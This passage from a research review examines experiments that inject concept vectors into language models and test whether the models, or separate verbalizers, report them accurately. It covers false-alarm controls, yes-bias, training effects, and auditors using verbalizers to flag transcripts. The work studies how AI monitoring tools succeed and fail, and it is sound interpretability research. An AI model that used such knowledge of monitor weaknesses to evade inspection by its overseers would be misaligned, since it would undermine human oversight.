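| Book | 0 | 62 | 2 |
| Snow | 2 | 41 | 30 |
| Nothing | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| **Hit rate minus the control rate** | **54** | **22** | **29** |

"Book" has the highest hit rate, but after subtracting the mentions in control trials it has the smallest gain. The average hit rate for the three concepts falls from 49% to 35%.

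The rows for other injected concepts can reveal false alarms that the control row misses. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen3-235B's default guess was "apple". It never guessed this in control trials, because it claimed no injections there, but it did so wrongly in about 6% of injection trials. A 6% hit rate for a vector labeled "apple" would therefore be no better than the default guess, even though the control rate is zero. A default word affects the average hit rate across concepts much less when there are many concepts. A model that always said "apple" would score 2% on a list of 50 concepts that included it, and 0.1% on a list of 821.

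Further training can change which words a verbalizer mentions without cause. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the Qwen autoencoder to describe activation differences, with a bonus for naming the target word. On copies with secret words it had not seen in training, the average hit rate rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Before training, the descriptions mentioned "leaf" about 5% of the time for every copy. This stopped after training, but the autoencoder began to mention "snow" for several copies with other secret words, in up to 12.6% of readings. Each new version of a verbalizer therefore needs its own table.

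### Matching the controls

Control trials should use the same texts as injection trials, so that any words a verbalizer recovers from the text count equally in both. Bauer and colleagues think activation oracles are hard to evaluate mainly because this kind of text inversion has to be controlled for. The steering-sensitivity score of Bazzani and Mossing doesn't subtract mentions of a concept that would occur without an injection. Such mentions are probably rare on random web pages for most of their 58 concepts. But the score fell after they penalized false claims, and part of that drop could come from fewer chance mentions.

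Their test for invented facts includes a control of this kind. The judge rates how strongly a description suggests that the model made something up. When the model made nothing up, about 1% of descriptions still reach the cutoff.

The question has to match too, especially if it names the concept. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma 108 photographs and chose a concept absent from each. Without an injection, no caption mentioned the absent concept. Injecting the matching picture vector at the image tokens made the concept appear in 87% of captions, while injecting a different concept's vector never did. When the researchers instead asked whether the object was in the picture, Gemma said yes for 7% of photographs without an injection and 12% to 19% with one. Vectors for other concepts and random vectors had similar effects on this question, so the extra "yes" answers were not evidence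 of the injected concept.

Token position matters because a verbalizer's output varies with it. In the experiment with secret words, many of the hits came from the chat template and the system prompt, before the user's message. The activations there are the same whatever the user writes. A control run on 20 user messages therefore tests the same activation 20 times at each of these positions. An average over all positions can also hide a position where the verbalizer's output includes a word nearly every time.

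Finally, control trials need the same number of descriptions as injection trials. Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted a word in their table if any of four sampled descriptions mentioned it. If a single description mentions the word without cause with probability p, and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of K descriptions does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

By this formula, the 40% rate for "book" corresponds to about 12% per description. Comparing a hit rate from four descriptions with a false alarm rate from one would make the verbalizer look much better than it is. Suppose the word also appears in 30% of single descriptions when it is the right answer.

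| Descriptions per trial | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 12% | 18 |
| 4 | 76% | 40% | 36 |
| 16 | 99.7% | 87% | 13 |

More descriptions help at first, but with 16 the word appears in nearly every trial, with or without the injection. False alarms accumulate in the same way when an auditor reads many tokens of one transcript. In the earlier experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, one description out of fifty was enough to flag a transcript. With a false alarm rate of only 1% per description, that rule would flag about 39% of transcripts without cause.

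## Rival explanations of a correct report

Suppose an experimenter injects the concept vector for "bread" into a model, and the model answers that it detects an injected thought about bread. The answer is correct, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The injection may have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question and more likely to produce "bread" as the next word. In that case the model would give the right report without detecting anything about its own state.

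### Four conditions for an introspective report

Lindsey calls a report introspective if it meets four conditions:

1. Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: the influence of the state on the description does not run through the model's own output. A model that works out from its odd earlier replies that someone has tricked it into breaking its rules fails this condition, because any reader could work out the same thing.
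4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about its state before or while it reports, and does not merely translate the state into words.

A known-answer test covers the first two conditions fairly directly, since the experimenter chooses the concept and can change it or leave it out. Lindsey's rule about order is meant to secure the third, as is the fixed earlier reply that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use. Ferrara adds a second copy of the model as a safeguard and gives it only the visible output. A self-report counts as evidence of anything internal only if it is more accurate than this copy's guess.

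The fourth condition is the hardest to test. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", and then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and completes the sentence with "love". The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but nothing in the model recognized a thought about love before the word appeared.

Lindsey therefore asks whether the model notices an injected thought. A "love" vector has an obvious way to make the model say "love" but no obvious way to make it say "yes", so a "yes" suggests an extra step in which the model registers something about its state. It may register very little, such as that the thought is out of place. Lindsey does not identify a representation of this information inside the model and calls this an important limitation.

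Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, use "causal bypassing" to describe an intervention that produces an accurate report by a route that does not depend on the state being reported. They consider thought injection the only experiment they know of that effectively rules this out. That defense applies more to the model's "yes" than to its naming of the concept, because a "bread" vector can lead directly to the word "bread". Much of the argument therefore depends on showing that the "yes" is not a side effect of the injection.

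### A push toward "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To check, an experimenter can inject the same vectors and ask unrelated questions to which the answer is no. Lindsey did this with Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the check with 20 questions and 15,000 injection trials per model. In each model, injection noticeably increased "yes" answers to only one question that normally got a "no". Qwen3-235B answered "yes" in 22.7% of trials when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 11.2% when asked whether snakes have eyelids.

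Questions with an obvious answer are a weak control, however. A uniform push multiplies the odds of "yes" by the same factor k for every question:

odds after injection = k · odds before injection

Suppose a general push toward "yes" multiplies the odds of that answer by k = 66. If the chance of a "yes" to a question about injected thoughts starts at 1% (odds of 1 to 99), it rises to 40% (66 to 99). If the chance of a "yes" to a question about whether the Earth is flat starts at 0.001%, it rises to only 0.07%, and an experimenter who counts answers would see no change. If the model is evenly split on a question, the chance of a "yes" rises from 50% to 98.5%. A general push should therefore show up most clearly on questions the model is unsure about.

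Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B control questions that were not about injections. The injection changed the probability of "yes" by up to 39.1 percentage points for questions about injections, by less than 0.2 points for control questions with obvious answers and by at most 8.0 points for ambiguous ones. A uniform push toward "yes" strong enough to explain the 39.1 points should have changed the probability much more for the ambiguous questions. But for questions with definite answers that the model often gets wrong, the probability changed by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions it changed more than for the questions about injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that a diffuse disturbance might happen to affect introspective questions more than factual ones.

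In one small model, a general push toward "YES" explains the whole effect. *Detecting the Disturbance* measures the gap between Llama-3.1-8B's logits for "YES" and "NO", the scores a model converts into probabilities. Without an injection the gap was −3.96, so the model strongly favored "NO". Injecting a concept at layer 0 with a strength of 5 raised the gap by 3.19 when the question was about an injected thought, and by 3.22 for factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Measured against the baseline, the first shift looks like 97.3% detection accuracy, although the model still favored "NO" on average. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average.

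*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), a later study by three of the same researchers, reports this correlation again but draws opposite conclusions in its main text and an appendix. The main text covers the same 40 combinations and attributes the apparent detection to a general push. The appendix reports a correlation of 0.999 for different layers and strengths, with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as the control question, and concludes that the model's "yes" answers reflect genuine sensitivity to the injection.

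The correlation supports the main text's explanation. If Llama were sensitive to injections in particular, its answers about injections would change with layer and strength while its control answers stayed roughly constant, so the two would probably correlate little. The appendix cites a mean control signal of −0.006 ± 0.033, close to zero, as evidence against a general push. But the main text gives the same figure for the difference between the two signals. The appendix figure is most likely that difference, mislabeled, and a difference close to zero means that the signal was no stronger for the question about injections than for the control.

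Tasks without a "yes" or "no" answer avoid the problem. In the location task of *Detecting the Disturbance*, the prompt contains ten numbered sentences, and the model has to give the number of the one with the injection. The researchers run each set of sentences ten times, moving the injection to a different sentence each time, so a model can't score well by favoring one number or picking out an odd sentence. Llama-3.1-8B was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In the strength task, two sentences receive the same vector at different strengths, and the model has to pick the stronger injection. The researchers then swap the strengths and ask again. Accuracy reached 83% for strengths of 3 and 7, compared with 50% by chance.

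Both results come from injections in the first few layers. Accuracy fell to chance for injections in later layers. In the study by Hahami and colleagues, the same model located 100% of injections at its best setting but 16.8% on average over all settings.

The location task shows that the model's answer depends on where the injection is, which a push toward "yes" can't explain. It does not show that the model represents the injection as an event in its own processing. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, the attention of all 32 heads in layer 3 increased most toward the altered sentence. The model may pick that sentence because it stands out, and *Detecting the Disturbance* attributes the ability to general-purpose mechanisms. It would help to know whether the model also picks the altered sentence when asked an unrelated question, such as which sentence is most surprising.

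*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests for a push in Gemma-3-27B by swapping parts of concept vectors. If a vector triggers a "yes" only because of its component along one particular direction, then swapping that component between concepts should swap their detection rates. Macar and colleagues used the direction from the average vector of the rarely detected concepts to the average vector of the others. They split each vector into its component along this direction and the remainder, then swapped one of these parts with the same part of a vector from the opposite group.

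| Concepts | Own vector | Component swapped | Remainder swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both parts matter about equally, so a single direction explains only some of the detections. The researchers also injected the difference between two concepts, A − B, and its reverse, B − A. A push along one direction could trigger a report for at most one of these, but both triggered reports in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts. This rules out a simple push toward "yes", although a mechanism that responds to the size of a disturbance in any direction would give the same result.

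Even an artificial push toward "yes" can lead to a correct report. When the prompt asks about injections before asking what the image shows, Gemma reports none of the concept vectors injected at layer 37. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added a second vector at layer 45 that pushes the model toward "yes" on this question. Gemma then reported 80% of injections and correctly named 38.7% of the concepts, with one false alarm in 12 controls. When the prompt asked about the image first, as it usually does, the same push raised the false alarm rate to 83%, and the model named thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness". The correct reports therefore combined a "yes" caused by the push with a name supplied by the concept vector. A concept vector that had both effects could pass Lindsey's test, so the experimenter also needs to know how often the injection alone makes the model say the word.

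### An impulse to say the word

An injection that makes a model likely to mention bread might also lead it to claim a detection, because doing so gives it a chance to mention bread. Lindsey tested this by changing the end of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected no thought, so it could mention bread either way. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials, close to the usual 20%, though 50 trials are too few to rule out a moderate drop. Macar and colleagues tried the same change on Gemma and Qwen3-235B, along with a prompt that rewards detection but penalizes any mention of a concept. Both models still detected a moderate share of injections and raised no false alarms.

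These prompts remove a reason to claim a detection, but they do not measure how often steering alone would produce the right name. The vision-language study by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measures this. Each trial pairs an image with a prompt explaining that the experimenter may inject a thought separate from the image. The model fills in one word for the main object it sees, "yes" or "no" for whether a thought was injected, and one word for the thought. In the main condition, the image is plain gray and the experimenters inject the vector only at the answer tokens. A trial counts as a success only if the model answers "yes", names the right concept as the thought, and names something else as the object.

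The steering-only control uses the same image and injection but never mentions thoughts. It replaces the last two fields with a request for "the first single word that comes to your mind". The researchers ran both versions on six models, using 150 concepts that are easy to picture, such as "guitar" and "penguin". For Qwen3.5-35B, the figures for the question about thoughts cover only 50 of these concepts. In the table, a name counted as correct only if it matched the concept exactly.

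| Model | Reports an injection | Names the concept when asked about thoughts | Names it under steering alone | Reports the concept as seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 5.3% | – | 48.7% |

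Only Gemma named the concept more often when asked about thoughts than when given the steering-only prompt. LLaVA did not follow the format of the steering-only prompt, so it could not be compared.

The size of Gemma's advantage depends on the scoring. An automatic rule that accepts loosely related words, such as "loyalty" for a dog, gives rates of 34.7% for the question about thoughts and 15.3% under steering alone. With a language model as judge, the rates are 33.3% and 5.3%. One of the researchers labeled 307 answers by hand without seeing the automatic scores, and agreed with exact matching 96.7% of the time but much less often with the lenient rule, so the wider gap is more credible. It may still be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for the question about thoughts, and another setting might have produced more hits under steering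 alone.

The other models fail the comparison for different reasons. Qwen3.5-4B's result mainly reflects how rarely it said "yes". It reported only 2.7% of injections, so its naming score could not exceed 2.7%, whatever information it had about the concept. Qwen3-VL-8B said "yes" to most injections and still named few concepts, which is better evidence that its names come from steering. Qwen3.5-35B's 6.0% is three correct names in 50 trials, too few to distinguish from its steering-only rate.

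### Thoughts reported as sights

Gemma also put the injected concept in the wrong field in 22.7% of trials, reporting it as part of the gray image. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues designed the separate fields to test reality monitoring, which is psychologists' term for the ability to tell perceived content from imagined content. If "pizza" was injected, a report that the picture shows a pizza identifies the right concept but the wrong source, so it fails Lindsey's accuracy condition.

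The error becomes more common when the concept enters where visual information normally does. Injections inside Gemma's vision encoder, the network that converts the image into input for the language model, made Gemma report seeing the concept in up to 43% of trials but never made it report an injected thought. An injection at the image tokens led Gemma to describe pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

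Photographs of everyday objects interfered with correct reports much as pictures of unrelated objects had earlier, cutting Gemma's success rate from 41.7% to 1.9%. In the earlier experiment, replacing a picture's activations with those of the gray image at layer 5 or 15 restored nearly all the successes. Replacement at layer 25 or later did not restore them, and Gemma reported the injected concept as visible in 69% to 77% of trials. The concept evidently still affected the answer, but the model treated it as part of the image.

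Naming the wrong source for a concept and failing to say "yes" can have different causes. The push toward "yes" described earlier recovered correct reports when Gemma's only error was not claiming a detection. With a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, which makes Gemma report many concepts as visible, the push raised claims of an injection to 39% but successes to only 2.7%. Gemma still reported the concept as the visible object in 49% of trials.

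Lindsey's copying task suggested that Claude models can keep an injected word apart from the text they are reading. Gemma's behavior with images shows that this separation can fail even in a model that passes the steering-only control. Gemma also failed a visual version of Lindsey's experiment with out-of-place words, in which the researchers wrote a wrong object into its answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. Injecting that object's vector beforehand led Gemma to accept the word in at most 1.3% of trials. It seems to have judged the answer by comparing it with the picture rather than consulting its own earlier state.

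### Any disturbance at all

A model might say "yes" in response to any disruption of its processing, regardless of content. Random vectors are the usual control, since they disturb the activations without representing a concept. In the gray-image condition, Gemma reported 44.7% of concept vectors and none of 150 random vectors with the same relative length. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, random noise of the same length as the concept vector hardly changed the probability of "yes". The length of the injected vector alone therefore does not explain the reports in either case.

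But two vectors of the same length can disrupt later computation by very different amounts. A concept vector lies along directions that later layers use, whereas much of a random vector may have no effect on them. Ferrara therefore proposes matching random vectors to real interventions by how much they disrupt later computation. This is difficult, and Ferrara achieved it for one of eight models, overshot for another and used vectors of a fixed length for the other six. Opus 4.1 reported Lindsey's reversed vectors about as often as the originals, which also suggests that detection may respond to any large displacement along directions that the model uses.

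Position also matters. At the image tokens, Gemma responded to the two kinds of vector in nearly the opposite way. It reported an injection in up to 46% of trials with random vectors, but in at most 2% with concept vectors made from pictures. In nearly half of the concept-vector trials, it described the concept as visible. The comparison is not exact because the random vectors were up to four times as strong. Still, it suggests that the model can report meaningless noise among the image tokens but describe a coherent false object as part of the picture.

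A general disturbance can't explain a correct name, because it contains no information that favors "guitar" over "penguin". Random vectors are therefore a control for the "yes", but the name needs a different control, which mismatched labels provide. The earlier check against those labels found no matches, so neither a favorite word nor lenient scoring can account for Gemma's hits.

### A strange prompt

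In Lindsey's design, only the trials with an injection have an unusual internal state. A model that merely registers that something is strange would therefore score the same as one that recognizes an intervention on its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel distinguish these two cases with trials they call "gaslight". The prompt opens with lines telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept, that nothing else matters and that it must bring the concept up in every response. The usual explanation of the experiment follows, but the researchers inject nothing.

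The first version of the test offers two answers, that a thought was injected or that nothing was. The table gives the share of trials in which each model claimed an injection.

| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Prompt pushes the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the prompt steered it toward the concept as when the researchers injected the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they often reported an injection when the concept came from the prompt.

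The two-answer version has no option for reporting that someone has manipulated the prompt, so the researchers added one. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B gave the following answers.

| What the researchers did | Answers "nothing" | Answers "injected thought" | Answers "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected the concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
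| Pushed the concept in the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model called real injections "injected thoughts" and "manipulated prompts" about equally often. With different wording, it favored "injected thought" for both real injections and manipulated prompts. They conclude that the reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity and are not evidence that a model monitors its own activations.

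One answer a defender of Lindsey's interpretation could give is that Llama showed some discrimination in the table, answering "injected thought" in 40.2% of injection trials but only 17.3% of trials with the manipulated prompt. The difference is not large relative to the variation between concepts, but it is in the right direction.

Llama also did badly at detecting manipulated prompts, which requires no introspection because the manipulation is visible in the text. It answered "nothing" 55% of the time and gave the right answer only slightly more often than when the prompt was clean. Since it missed a page of instructions about its supposed obsession, it may not have understood the task. If so, its confusion about injections is weak evidence about its access to its own states.

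The injection settings may have contributed too. The best setting used layer 2 of 80 for Llama-3.1-70B and, in the two-answer test, layer 8 for Gemma, far from layer 37, where Macar and colleagues measured 39% detection. A vector added that early goes through nearly all the processing an ordinary word would, so it is less surprising if the model fails to distinguish it from input. The researchers could not test the Claude models on which Lindsey based his claims.

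There is also a conceptual reply, which Singh and colleagues accept. A prompt that repeatedly mentions bread does put the concept of bread into the model's activations. If the model then reports a thought about bread, it may be right about its state and wrong only about where the thought came from. A model's success or failure at telling the sources apart therefore does not prove whether it has introspection.

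These replies do not answer their broader objection. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length would detect many injections, and its reports would be accurate, grounded and internal. Yet the rule would not represent the activation as a state of the system, any more than a metal strip that bends in the heat represents the temperature. The gates and evidence carriers in Gemma are more complicated, but they could still be an elaborate version of such a rule. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for a signal that generalizes to other kinds of abnormal processing and that the model uses for something besides the report, such as hedging an answer.

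### What a verbalizer has to rule out

A separate verbalizer does not need metacognition, because it is meant to translate another model's activation into words. Lindsey's fourth condition excludes this kind of translation. If a "bread" direction in the activation makes the verbalizer write "bread", it is working as intended. The debate over whether a "yes" reflects self-monitoring or sensitivity to anything strange therefore has little bearing on the accuracy of a verbalizer's descriptions.

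A correct description may not be grounded in the activations, because a verbalizer can produce one from the surrounding text or from its own knowledge. Singh and colleagues show that two earlier studies missed this possibility. In both, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the embeddings of the input words did about as well or better, so the models could have succeeded without access to their internal states. Injecting a concept that never appears in the text avoids this shortcut.

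A push toward "yes" is a problem for any verbalizer that answers yes-or-no questions, as activation oracles often do. If an oracle confirms that the model is thinking about bread, the experimenter should ask it about snow using the same activation. General disturbance is a problem when the verbalizer describes the model's condition rather than a specific topic. It might describe any abnormal activation as confusion or as suspicion of a test, and the experimenter could discover this only by injecting random vectors with a comparable effect.

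Source errors matter for verbalizers too, and the usual scoring misses them. Suppose the tested model reads a page about volcanoes while the experimenter injects "bread", and the verbalizer writes that the text is a recipe for sourdough. A judge who checks only whether the description refers to bread will mark it correct, but an auditor who believed the description would be wrong about what the model was reading.

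## How prompts and training change the score

A model that denies an injection may not have registered it, or may have registered it and answered "no" anyway because of the question's wording or the model's training. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter can keep the injection the same and change only the prompt. The new wording appears in both injection and control trials, so it can't indicate which trials contain an injection. If hits rise much more than false alarms, the extra correct answers must depend on something the injection left in the model.

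### Information behind a "no"

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They inject a concept while the model processes a fixed exchange and remove the vector before asking about it. They then begin the model's answer with "The answer is" and measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. This reveals shifts too small to see in a practical number of sampled answers.

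When the prompt only explained the experiment, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so sampled answers would almost always have been "no". The researchers then added a document to the prompt that describes how a transformer can draw on stored results from earlier tokens, argues that introspection is therefore possible, and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% in injection trials but only to 0.8% in control trials.

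A greater readiness to say "yes" can't explain this. In the signal-detection model described earlier, the first pair of rates gives a d′ of about 0.13. If the document had only lowered the threshold until false alarms reached 0.8%, hits would have risen to about 1.1%. The calculation is rough because it treats average probabilities as rates of answers, but the difference between 1.1% and 39.9% is large.

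The logit lens suggests that the model had registered the injection all along. From about layer 48 of 64, a few layers after the injection ends, the intermediate activations favor "yes" more in injection trials than in control trials. The gap is widest around layers 58 to 62, then shrinks sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not test why the gap shrinks, but they suggest that post-training may discourage unusual claims about the self, that such claims may be rare in training text, or that the model defaults to "no" on unfamiliar questions.

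### What 1.05 bits means

The same study measures how much the model's choice from a list reveals about which of nine concepts the experimenter injected. The measure is mutual information:

I = Σ P(i, j) · log₂ [ P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is the probability that the injected concept is i and the model chooses j, and the sum covers all pairs. With nine equally likely concepts, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. A model that always chose the right concept would score 3.17, and one that always chose "programming" would score 0.

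The score was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, a third of the maximum. An experimenter would gain roughly as much information as the higher score, one bit, by learning which half of the candidate list contained the concept.

Mutual information measures how well the model's choice predicts the injected concept, even if that choice is wrong. A model that always chose the concept after the correct one on a fixed list would score the full 3.17 bits with no correct answers. The real results include a mild case of this. With the document, the model chose "death" in 5.9% of trials with death injected, compared with an average of 10.7% across the nine concepts. Injecting "death" made the right answer less likely, but the difference still adds to the score.

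The figures also come from layer 62, before the late drop, so they describe what an experimenter can extract rather than what the model would answer. The highest score in the study, 1.66 bits, came from a poetically worded prompt, but with that prompt the model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance. So a prompt can make concepts easier to tell apart without making the model report that anything happened. Across all the prompts tested on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, higher scores tended to accompany better yes-or-no answers (a correlation of 0.68), but two larger models showed no significant correlation.

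### A false explanation works too

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the experiment with five documents or none. They scored each prompt on the accuracy measure introduced earlier, where chance is 50%. A correct description scored 50% alone and 70% with the document about introspection. A false description, claiming that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights, scored 84% with the same document. The model evidently did not need a correct description to score well, and it probably couldn't detect what the researchers had done to it.

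Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient, without describing a mechanism, did well on its own, scoring 68%. Adding meaningless Latin filler text raised the score to 84%, its best result. But the vague question is also easier, because an injected concept is salient, so a model can correctly answer "yes" without registering any intervention.

The best prompt for one model can be the worst for another. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the false alarm rate rose to 97%. That accuracy and false alarm rate imply a hit rate of about 73%, so the model claimed injections more often when there were none than when there was one. Qwen2.5-72B scored 55% with the correct description alone and 79% to 94% with any of the documents. *Can LLMs Introspect?* had found that the same model reported no injections, but a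 different prompt might have changed that result.

Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B were less sensitive to wording when Macar and colleagues tested them with seven prompts. Both still detected a moderate share of injections, with no false alarms, when the prompt gave the injection rate as 20% instead of the true 50% and told them to be conservative. Requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. Both models had fewer detections and more false alarms with two of the prompts, one that never mentioned injections and one that described them as strong associations on the tip of the tongue.

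The format of the conversation also matters. Gemma detected fewer injections when the researchers removed the usual chat format or swapped the roles of user and assistant, but it still raised no false alarms. It did raise false alarms when they recast the exchange as a story or as a dialogue between "Alice" and "Bob". The trial number can also cause them. Gemma raised none in trials numbered 1 to 10, but the words "Trial 30" reliably made it report a thought about apples when nothing had been injected.

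### From base model to assistant

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common preference training method.

Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, which has a public checkpoint from each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often reported an injection, but did so more often in control trials than in injection trials. The DPO checkpoint was the first with almost no false alarms and some true detections. It detected only about a tenth of injections, 9.8 points above its false alarm rate.

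Researchers trained the supervised checkpoint further on 5,000 pairs of answers, using the pairs in different ways to find out which part of preference training matters.

| Further training | Detection rate minus false alarm rate, in points | Detects and names the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Imitating the better answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| DPO with better and worse assigned at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
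| DPO with better and worse reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

Imitating the better answers did not help, so the benefit comes from contrasting them with worse ones. The topic of the pairs hardly matters. Training on multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9 points and on mathematics alone +7.8, though neither has an obvious connection to introspection. Naming improved much less than detection, and even after DPO the model detected and named only 7% of concepts. DPO also can't fully explain Gemma's result. It produced a gap of at most 4.6 points when applied to Gemma's base version, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished assistant.

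In Gemma, injections suppress the main gate much less clearly in the base version than in the assistant version. Post-training therefore seems to build part of the mechanism for reporting an injection, rather than only making the model more likely to use a mechanism it already has.

A base model can still report something about an injection. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* runs its location test on OLMo 3 32B, a close relative of the model above, at several stages of pretraining. Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe found the altered sentence among nine in 98.3% of trials, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. In the finished base model, before post-training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model reached the 89.6% mentioned earlier.

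The same probe was right in 37.2% of trials when the model's weights were still random, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Even in an untrained network, the injected vector leaves a trace that a classifier can find. A probe can show that information is available to be learned from, but not that the model has learned to use it, so the early gap is not enough to show that the model has learned the answer but doesn't report it.

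### Less denial

Assistant training also teaches models to deny having thoughts or feelings, which might suppress true reports. In the comparison by Macar and colleagues described earlier, the ordinary Gemma assistant detected 10.8% of injections, while a version modified to refuse less detected 63.8%. False alarms rose much less. The share of injections that the model both detected and correctly named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The modified version named the concept correctly in about 38% of its detections, compared with 43% for the ordinary assistant, so the additional reports were nearly as accurate as the original ones.

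Four other models also improved, though OLMo's largest gain, after subtracting false alarms, was 14.6 points, compared with 58.2 for Gemma. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained five assistants on preference pairs in which the better answer affirmed having internal states, or something that plays the same role, and the worse one denied it. Detection generally rose and false alarms stayed near zero. Training on pairs that taught only a more emotional style produced many false alarms, and training on pairs that taught tentative wording had no effect. This is fairly good evidence that the habit of denying internal states, specifically, was keeping the assistants from reporting concepts they had detected.

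Weakening that habit doesn't always produce an accurate report. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected a direction for pain into Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B while they worked on ordinary tasks. The models then chose between pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional content, and nothing. Ferrara also tested a copy of Qwen that other researchers had trained to stop denying feelings. Across three models, three wordings and four strengths, the models never named pain in 35 of the 36 combinations. In the remaining one, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the same 120 when it saw only the text of its earlier answer.

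A probe reading the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The copy of Qwen trained not to deny feelings answered differently from the original, but it had only switched to another default answer. Under one wording, it chose the push without emotional content between 90% and 96% of the time, whichever direction Ferrara injected and even when there was no injection.

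### One vector for every trial

Macar and colleagues also looked for the smallest change that would improve Gemma's reports. They trained a bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to one layer's output in every trial, using 400 concepts. The correct answer was "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and the concept's name after an injection, and a plain denial otherwise.

On 100 concepts held out of training, the best bias vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 54.7 points, without causing any false alarms. The bias vector is the same in every trial, so the information about whether a concept was injected, and which one, has to come from the rest of the model. This result is therefore the clearest evidence that Gemma's ordinary score understates what it can report. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes Gemma report more assertively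 when there is an injection. The vector also suppresses the main gate, as an injection normally does.

Forced identification, which already bypasses the denial, rose by 21.9 points. So the vector made the concept's name easier to produce, in addition to removing a reluctance to say "yes".

### Training on the test itself

Fine-tuning can change far more of a model than one vector. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report and name injections of 500 concepts. Half of the training examples about injections contained a concept vector to name. The rest contained random noise, no injection, or a vector combined with a prompt that suggested a different concept. The researchers injected each vector only at the last token of the prompt, so the vector was not directly steering the model while it wrote its answer.

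The next test used 121 new concepts. The best detector, Qwen2.5-32B, went from detecting 7.9% of injections to 95.5%, and named 71.2% correctly. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% and named 29.1% correctly. No model raised a false alarm on a prompt without an injection. The test plan has 125 such prompts, and by the earlier formula, zero false alarms in 125 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.4%.

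Testing on held-out concepts rules out simple memorization, but all of these vectors came from the same method, essentially Lindsey's. Rivera and Africa therefore tested the fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on vectors built by other methods and scaled to the same length.

| How the vector was made | Cosine similarity to the training recipe's vector | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | 1.00 | 89% |
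| Logistic-regression classifier | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

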